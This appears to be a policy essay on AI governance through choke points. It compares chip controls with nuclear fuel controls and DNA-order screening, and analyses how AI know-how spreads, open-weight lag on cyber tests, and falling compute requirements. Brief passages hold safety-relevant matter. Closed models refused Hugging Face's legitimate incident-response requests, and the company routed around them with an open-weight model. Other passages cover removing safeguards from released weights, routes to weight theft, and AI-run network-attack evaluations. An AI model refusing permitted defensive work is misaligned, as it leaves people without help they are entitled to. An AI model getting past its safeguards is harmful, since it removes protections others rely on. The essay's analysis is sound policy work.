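If many countries could make the fuel and only ten have built weapons, most of the others must have held back for reasons other than being unable to make it. Kemp told MIT News that most capable countries seem content to have the option. A country that faces no serious threat gains little from a bomb, and it could lose its good relations with the United States and other opponents of proliferation. Some countries also have a guarantee of protection from a nuclear power, so they have much less reason to build their own weapons. Kemp adds that many governments see going without the bomb as part of being a responsible member of the international community.

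Most of them have also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. When Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, discussed Kemp's study in 2014, only South Sudan and four nuclear-armed states were outside the treaty. He counted nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work, and wrote that all but Iraq and Syria had given it up, by choice or under persuasion, well short of a weapon. This makes the record look better than it is, because North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, one such case in more than forty years is far from what Kennedy feared. Jenkins thinks that members value the security the treaty gives them and don't want an arms race with their neighbours.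 A country that starts late also can't be sure it won't be attacked before it has a bomb.

Civilian nuclear power trains engineers and provides equipment that can help a country build weapons, but Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that it also creates political obstacles. A country with reactors attracts more scrutiny, so others are more likely to notice a weapons programme, and the country has more to lose from sanctions.

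Nobody can say how much each of these causes contributed, because the same countries often had an American guarantee, signed the treaty, received inspectors and faced export controls in the same decades. The treaty and the controls on material also overlap, since inspectors check a country's promise largely by accounting for its uranium and plutonium. They could never check a promise not to think about bomb design. Material can therefore be worth controlling even when it is no longer scarce, as long as inspectors can find it. Kemp's work also shows that a small secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect, which limits this approach.

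Berglas's explanation of why we are alive is therefore doubtful for states. It is more plausible for terrorists, who aren't bound by treaties and have no trade partners to threaten them. No terrorist group is known to have made its own fissile material. Selden, looking back after the attacks of September 2001, thought a group could develop a weapon if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. But few groups have tried, so a lack of interest may partly explain why none is known to have made the material.

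### Viruses from mail-order DNA

Anyone who wanted to work with a dangerous virus once needed a sample from a patient, an animal or a laboratory freezer, and governments could guard samples. After vaccination wiped out smallpox, the only declared stocks of the virus were in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer of Stony Brook University in New York reported that they had made infectious poliovirus without starting from a sample. They used the published genetic sequence, which is about 7,500 letters long, and ordered the DNA from a commercial supplier. In 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have died out in nature and has a genome nearly thirty times as long as poliovirus's. They also bought the DNA, and the project cost about $100,000,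 according to press reports. They wanted to develop a better vaccine, but critics objected that the work also brought the synthesis of smallpox closer.

Synthesis let both laboratories make a virus without access to guarded samples. The information they needed was public, and they could order the DNA from a company. But both projects also relied on experience that a DNA supplier couldn't provide. Wimmer's laboratory had published the poliovirus sequence in 1981, and Evans was an established specialist in poxviruses.

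### Making DNA scarce again for the wrong buyers

Screening is meant to restore a choke point, this time at the companies that make DNA. Before filling an order, a supplier compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. This makes DNA hard to get for people who should not have it, while ordinary researchers can still buy what they need.

For years suppliers screened orders voluntarily. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article in *The Scientist* from within the synthesis industry, called for a mandatory federal standard with audits and penalties. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reported that some American companies and many foreign ones skipped screening to save money. This saving gives them an advantage over companies that screen. A 2024 US framework tried to change this by requiring federally funded researchers to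 use suppliers that screened. The center estimated that federal money supported about 75% of US life-science research.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its terms. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening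 system has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

This is a condition on federal money, though, so it doesn't bind laboratories, companies or individuals who don't receive it. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding.

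*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, describes the reactions of biosecurity specialists, who mostly welcomed the policy but thought it incomplete. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected it to make misuse harder, but worried that someone could divide an order among suppliers so that none of them saw the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Many older machines are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back. She also noted that a pathogen's DNA can be altered without making it from scratch.

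Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced *S. 3741* (2026), which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write regulations on synthesis security. The House has a separate bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was urging Congress to combine them and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. California was considering a state version.

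American rules don't apply abroad, but Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. This is plausible for companies that want American customers, but companies that don't need them would not have this reason to screen. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

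### How far the comparisons fit AI

The nuclear comparison fits AI best where Berglas used it, to contrast know-how that anyone can read with material that takes a large industrial plant to make. Outsiders can also count chips, as inspectors count nuclear fuel. How much tacit skill AI laboratories hold is a separate question, but the nuclear record is a reason not to assume that their publications convey everything they know.

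The biggest difference is that the compute needed for a given AI ability has been falling severalfold each year, while the fuel needed for a bomb has not. Nuclear controls weakened because countries got better at making a product that stayed much the same. Chip controls face that pressure and a falling requirement as well. In their favour, a leading chip factory is far harder to build than a 1960s centrifuge, and its technology keeps advancing, which makes it hard for a newcomer to catch up. But if better methods make a dangerous ability possible on ten-year-old chips, a newcomer only needs to be able to make those.

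A bomb also can't be copied. Someone who steals one would need as much fuel to make a second as the first took, so fuel controls kept working after 1945. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them. In this respect AI is closer to synthetic viruses, which reproduce themselves and whose genetic sequences can also be stored as files.

Berglas's plutonium car is amusing because hardly anyone wants plutonium, but almost everyone wants chips, so a strict limit on them would burden ordinary people in a way that fuel controls never did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep the nuclear weapons they already had, so the strongest states gave up little by enforcing it. A worldwide moratorium on faster chips would take most from the countries that lead in making and using them, and it would need those countries' support. Controls that hold back rivals and exempt a favoured builder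 are much more like the treaty, and probably easier to agree on for that reason.

Screening of DNA orders has fairly close counterparts in computing. A cloud provider can check its customers as a DNA supplier does, but it has no control over a gaming computer at home, just as the supplier has none over an old benchtop synthesiser. Synthesisers that refuse unauthorised jobs resemble the proposed chips that an authority could restrict remotely. But DNA suppliers screen orders of any size for dangerous content, while a rule on training compute is based on quantity because the content is so hard to judge from outside. This makes the compute rule more vulnerable to better training methods, which reduce the amount of compute needed.

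The two fields also differ in timing. American regulators took 24 years after the poliovirus paper to adopt a screening policy backed by verification and penalties, and that policy still doesn't cover private buyers. During those years, DNA synthesis moved from specialist companies onto laboratory benches. Regulators of AI chips, by contrast, can still start with a handful of manufacturers and cloud companies.

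## How AI know-how spreads from the laboratories that produce it

Nuclear history is a reason to doubt premise 2 of the choke-point argument, that nobody can contain the know-how. How far the premise holds for AI depends on what is spreading, because some of the things rivals want from a laboratory are easier to protect than others.

Of the four things that can spread from a laboratory, the news that something is possible is the hardest to keep secret. A company can't sell a product without revealing that it exists, and rivals then no longer worry that they are chasing an idea that will never work. The method is a little easier to hide. A rival who learns it knows which of many plausible ideas worked and can skip the rest. People gain practical skill by running the training themselves. They learn, for example, which settings make a run collapse and how to keep thousands of chips working together.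 This skill saves failed attempts, and it spreads mostly through the people who have it. The finished weights save the most work, since they make training unnecessary. A laboratory can keep them on its own servers, so they are the easiest of the four to contain until a copy gets out.

### Six routes out of the laboratory

The simplest route is publication. In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, a neural network that handles all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another. A year later OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model. OpenAI still had to supply about 7,000 books to train the model on, a training procedure and a month of computing on eight graphics processors.

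A published method helps some readers more than others. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) and his colleagues at the University of Chicago compared improvements that help at any scale with improvements that help only when a builder has a lot of compute. On a small model, three improvements of the first kind together cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5. They credit the transformer with a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale. If they are right, someone with only a few chips would gain rather little from reading about the biggest advances. Their own model was too small to test those advances, though, so they relied on other people's results for this part. The comparison is also more relevant to discovering a method than to copying one, since a follower doesn't have to repeat the search.

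Staff who change employers take their practical skills with them. In the summer of 2025, Meta had enormous computing power and a disappointing model, Llama 4. It hired researchers from OpenAI, including Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's o1 model, and Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory that July. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark. It scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 156.1 a month earlier. Meta supplied the chips, the data and about nine months of work. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new staff, but a shortage of chips had clearly not held Meta back. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

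Followers can also discover a secret method for themselves. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now called RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977, so secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of about four years. The MIT researchers had to do all the mathematics themselves, although two other researchers had already published the idea of such a system.

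Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then spent less than $100 training LLaMA, a small Meta model, to answer in the same way, and called the result Alpaca. Those figures exclude the training of LLaMA itself, which took Meta about 82,000 chip-hours. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained this way picked up the stronger model's style but little of its factual knowledge, so a follower who wants more than the style needs to start with a good model.

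A developer can also give the weights away. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for later that month. Users then need only the hardware to run the model, but @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes Kimi K3 as too large to run locally in practice. Open-weight models also help people who defend computers. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai.

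The last route is theft. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone with access leaked them on a public forum, and by 10 March a programmer had released software that ran the model on a laptop. The leak gave people who downloaded the file the same weights that a break-in would have. Thieves can also take methods. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software in 2022 and 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. To use the chip designs, he would still have needed a foundry to make the chips.

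### From o1 to R1

Know-how about reasoning models spread by several of these routes within a few months. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and gets a reward when they succeed. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to work on an answer. It withheld the details and hid the model's raw working from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. So rivals knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try.

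On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper explaining the method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the interval at 130 days.

DeepSeek began with V3, a general language model it had already trained. In its simplest experiment it gave V3 mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program could check. V3 tried each problem many times, and each attempt got a reward, *r*, for being right and for setting out its working in the required format. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

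advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose V3 makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to show the model how to reason. With this training, V3's score on the AIME, a demanding American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The finished R1 also learned from several thousand worked examples and went through further rounds of training, partly to make its reasoning readable.

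Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek announced its model, and Moonshot's researchers had also concluded that simple rewards were enough, without the elaborate search procedures many people had expected. Two teams published much the same answer four months after o1, which is fairly good evidence that OpenAI could not have kept the method secret for long.

DeepSeek later reported that the reasoning training had cost $294,000, which covers renting the chips for the final runs but excludes the cost of V3. DeepSeek says V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries, and renting chips by the hour is a very different expense from owning a cluster. V3 was still cheap, and Josephson compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose final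 run took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100. He attributes the difference to better methods, the most important of which work best at scale.

Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reported reproducing the basic effect for about $30, with a small model that learned a number puzzle. This shows how easily the method spread, but their model was far less capable than R1. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) got further by distillation, training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on just 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on some competition mathematics. Alibaba had already paid for the expensive part, training the original model on 18 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words).

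A more revealing attempt came in March 2025 from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues applied DeepSeek's published algorithm to one of Alibaba's models and scored 30 on the AIME, where DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same model. Yu and colleagues complained that DeepSeek and OpenAI had concealed key details, then worked out several changes and reached 50. The 17-point gap gives a rough idea of how much know-how DeepSeek's paper had left out, and a strong team made up the difference in about two months.

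DeepSeek's own paper also reports that the same Alibaba model scored 72.6 when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead of using reinforcement learning. For a follower with a smaller model, access to a strong model's answers was much more useful than the method that had produced them.

### The dispute over distillation

That result helps explain why American companies object so strongly to rivals who distil their models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. Later that year, during the peer review of the R1 paper for *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's training data came from the web and would have included AI-written text, so OpenAI's claim and DeepSeek's answer can both be true. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek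 could not simply have copied it from the product.

In February 2026 Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders can't easily check the totals or tell what the companies did with the answers. If Anthropic's count is right, DeepSeek's share is equal to less than a fifth of the number of examples, 800,000, that it used to distill R1 into smaller models. That many exchanges could improve a model, as the 1,000 examples in *s1* did, but could not replace the training of a large one.

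The dispute reached the White House in July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared. According to @IT, officials stepped up their accusations of illicit distillation and suggested that they might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with a letter against restricting open models, which Microsoft and IBM also signed. OpenAI and Google added their names a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. The letter did not settle whether the accusations were true. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

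The law offers little help to companies that accuse others of distilling their models. It is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights, so the companies complain that distillers have broken their terms of service. They have put more effort into technical defences. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers now commonly hide their models' raw reasoning. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with these measures. If so, they work to some extent, but a company that sells its model's answers to millions of customers can't prevent all of them from saving those answers.

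### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly measures the combined effect of all these routes. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated it at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better. Because scores on the index are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and they counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

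This test is generous because it could count Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, even though Kimi scored 151.6 and Gemini had scored 153.5 five months earlier. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. They also point out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and that leading laboratories don't always release their best models. Both problems make the true lag longer than the estimate.

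*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured the lag in hacking ability, which matters more for safety than a general average does. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

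AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a real company might have. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared. GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Followers may not catch up with these newer models as quickly as they did with the older ones.

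Kimi K3 was an early test of this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on about 20. Open-weight models had improved quickly but were still well behind the best American ones.

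Other estimates run from two months to eight. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that figure on GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Raschka's estimate is the most recent and among the shortest. He found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, matched a score on a general index that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

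Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model 368. The gap looks much wider on another of the company's indexes, where Tom's Hardware reports scores of 47 and 65, but that index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months if the defences against distillation hold.

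The measured lag also depends on how one counts. Raschka's method counts back to when a closed model first reached the open model's score, which puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind in July 2024. Yet *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test called WeirdML, finds that more than a year passed before that generation of Llama matched GPT-4. Both can be right, because GPT-4 had been out for a long time before any open-weight model equalled it. Someone planning defences against a new closed model needs to know how long followers will take to match it, and nobody can know that in advance.

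Models with equal scores aren't necessarily equally useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the contrast suggests that the practical lag in early 2025 was longer than 130 days.

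All these figures describe well-funded followers. The lag is roughly how long a small group must wait before it can download a comparable model, but we can't use it to estimate how long the group would take to train one, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI employ skilled researchers and have thousands of chips.

### Can laboratories keep more to themselves?

Laboratories already publish less than they used to. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size, data sources and training compute. It withheld all three from its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI lists a training compute of 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, but has no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

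Some companies that used to release weights have become more cautious too. @IT reports that Meta released Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, took 96 days to release Llama 3.1's, and never released those of Behemoth, its largest planned Llama. Meta's Muse Spark is closed. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, although a licence does little to stop someone willing to break it.

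Keeping methods secret probably delays rivals by only months, since R1 followed o1 by four. The delay might be longer where the skill is harder to learn. Meta had plenty of published research and still hired people who had done the work. But AI skill is less tied to individuals than skill in bomb design, because much of it ends up in code, settings and records of past runs, which can leak as files.

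Weights are the strongest case for containment. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to steal them, from bribing employees to breaking into the data centre. They defined five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most capable states making an all-out effort. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. They expected that reaching the highest level would take years more work and help from governments.

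The size of a large model's weights makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the system that holds it can send out only one megabyte a second, copying the whole file takes more than eleven days, which gives the laboratory time to notice. Anthropic introduced such a limit in May 2025, along with a rule that no employee can access the weights alone. It designed these measures mainly against criminals and ordinary insiders, and did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated states.

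Even perfect security would protect only the laboratory that had it. If a rival reaches the same ability a few months later and publishes its weights, the first laboratory's security will have delayed the spread of that ability by only those months. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare, because nobody can recall weights once they are released, and users can remove the safeguards. To make the interval much longer, governments would have to persuade or compel every capable developer to keep its weights closed. Few of the best open-weight models come from American companies, and the Chinese government backs several of the leading Chinese developers through a state fund of about $8 billion. According to @IT, the government sees open-weight models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030.

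## How fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls

Premise 4 of the choke-point argument is that better know-how reduces the hardware a dangerous AI needs. Nearly all researchers who try to measure this effect find it, but their estimates of its speed differ by more than a factor of ten. A small group would have to wait about a decade to match one of today's largest training runs on the slower estimates, and about two years on the faster ones.

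### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose that training a system with a certain ability takes *C*₀ FLOP today, and that the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it is

*C*₀ ÷ *g*ᵗ

If *g* is 3, a run that takes 900 units of compute today will take 300 next year and 100 the year after. A group that can get only one *k*th of today's requirement has to wait until *g*ᵗ equals *k*, and the number of years this takes is

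*t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm.

A group with eight H100 chips can perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is realistic for training. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. That is a plausible size for a leading model, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest runs at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.5, so the computing power needed for the same ability falls to what the group can perform in a year after 7.8 years if *g* is 3, and after 3.7 years if *g* is 10.

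Hardware also gets cheaper. If a fixed budget buys *h* times as much compute each year, the wait shrinks to ln *k* ÷ (ln *g* + ln *h*). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) takes Moore's law to mean a 32-fold gain over ten years, which makes *h* about 1.4.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Years to close the gap with the same eight chips | Years if the budget also buys 1.4 times as much compute each year |
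|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Cheaper hardware saves the group almost two years when *g* is 3, but only about two months when *g* is 60. Chip controls could remove that saving by keeping new chips scarce, but they could not change the figures in the middle column, because those assume the group uses only chips it already has. In every case the group then needs another year for the training run.

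The result depends much more on *g* than on *k*. If the run needed ten times as much compute, the group would wait only one more year at *g* = 10, or about two more at *g* = 3.

These figures show what would happen if a trend continued unchanged for years. They are not forecasts, because the trend may not continue. The formula has no minimum, so over enough time it would put the computing power needed to train a chatbot close to zero. *The Closing Window* (2026), which reviews the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers a case nearly as extreme. It warns that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The past rate of improvement is little evidence of whether any method could ever achieve that.

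The formula also holds the ability fixed while the leading developers keep advancing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. By the time the group matched today's leading system, the leaders would be far ahead. Their lead doesn't help if today's system is already dangerous. If the danger begins at a higher level of ability, the true starting requirement is larger than 5 × 10²⁶, and nobody knows by how much.

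### Three a year, or six

The usual baseline for *g* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted the text in two standard collections. It fits an equation that separates the effect of larger models and more data from the effect of a later date. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), so it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

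This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It probably understates recent progress because it leaves out the later training that turned such models into assistants and then into reasoning models. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the result badly in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

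Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different approach. A single test is of little use for measuring progress over many years, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of ability, and related a model's place on the scale to its training compute:

ability = *s* × ln(compute) + *b*

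Here *s* is the gain in ability for each unit increase in ln(compute), and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The paper estimates *s* from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, so that only the compute varied. The average across three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. That rise allows ln(compute) to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, without any loss of ability. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

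This estimate of 6 has a range of 1 to 50, mainly because *s* is based on only twelve Llama models. Llama 2 alone would give a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone a factor of 20. When *s* is low, extra compute appears to help little, so the calculation attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

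They also checked their result by looking directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. This gave estimates of a 2- to 400-fold improvement per year, with a median of about 10, but they considered this check unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and had used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, it would be a 240-million-fold improvement. The more likely explanation is that xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got.

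### The case for a much faster rate

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, uses this direct comparison as its main method. Its author took models' scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten tests, and their training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each score, in steps of five points, he picked out every model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model with that score. He then plotted these models' compute against their release dates and calculated the yearly fall from the slope of the best-fitting line.

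The median slope was a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was 57, which he rounded to 60. His overall estimate for the following year was about 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh as much, and scored higher. If that pace held for a full year, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of over 40.

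Readers raised several objections in the comments on the analysis. One pointed out that the slopes for individual scores ran from 2 a year to about 30,000, which is a bad sign in a method meant to find a single rate. Each line went through at most eight models. The same reader suspected that much of the result came from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used compute lavishly. The author recalculated without them and got 44 instead of 57, while the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew that point.

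Two other objections are harder to answer. The first is that developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Either would make newer models look more able than they are. The second is that later models are more likely to be reasoning models, which use more compute each time they are run, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used in running the model. The author accepted the point about tests as an important limitation. He thought running costs were too small to matter to someone planning serious harm, and cited a study in which AI-written exploits for software flaws cost about $24 per success. His critic replied that running costs do matter for tasks at the edge of what models can usefully do.

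As the author acknowledged, choosing record-holders can also mislead because estimates of training compute are often guesses, and a guess that is much too low creates a false record. An early version of his analysis gave a factor of about 200 because a couple of database entries were wrong.

Even so, the two sides ended up closer than the exchange suggests. The critic forecast that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in a year, although he thought such scores would exaggerate the real progress. Both agreed that 3-fold a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some system has already reached.

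### Why one set of data can give several answers

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show this with one set of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much each model's score depended on its compute, its release date, its developer and factors specific to that model.

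Progress shared across the whole field reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3 a year, which is close to the old baseline. But the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed, rather low score needed 50 times less compute by the end of that period. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. Spread over two years, those factors would be about 7 and 90 a year. The same data can therefore support a slow rate or a very fast one, depending on whether we follow the typical model or the most efficient one.

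The difference comes from unusually efficient developers and models. Some developers got up to 61 times as much from their compute as others, and even within a single company the best-trained models were far more efficient than the worst. All ten major developers did better than the typical small one. A small group would be unwise to count on matching the most efficient developers unless those developers had published their methods in enough detail to copy.

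Which rate applies also depends on whether anyone has already built the system. MIRI's figures are for followers, who know that the ability is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers. Someone trying to reach an ability for the first time has neither advantage. The slower rates would therefore be more relevant if governments enforced a worldwide moratorium before anyone built a dangerous AI, and the faster rates if a company had already built one and sold access to it.

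In an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, a contributor to some of these estimates guesses that the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 10 a year, counting all stages of training. He gives an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50, and says his guess might change from day to day. With the eight chips, that range means a wait of between two and twelve years.

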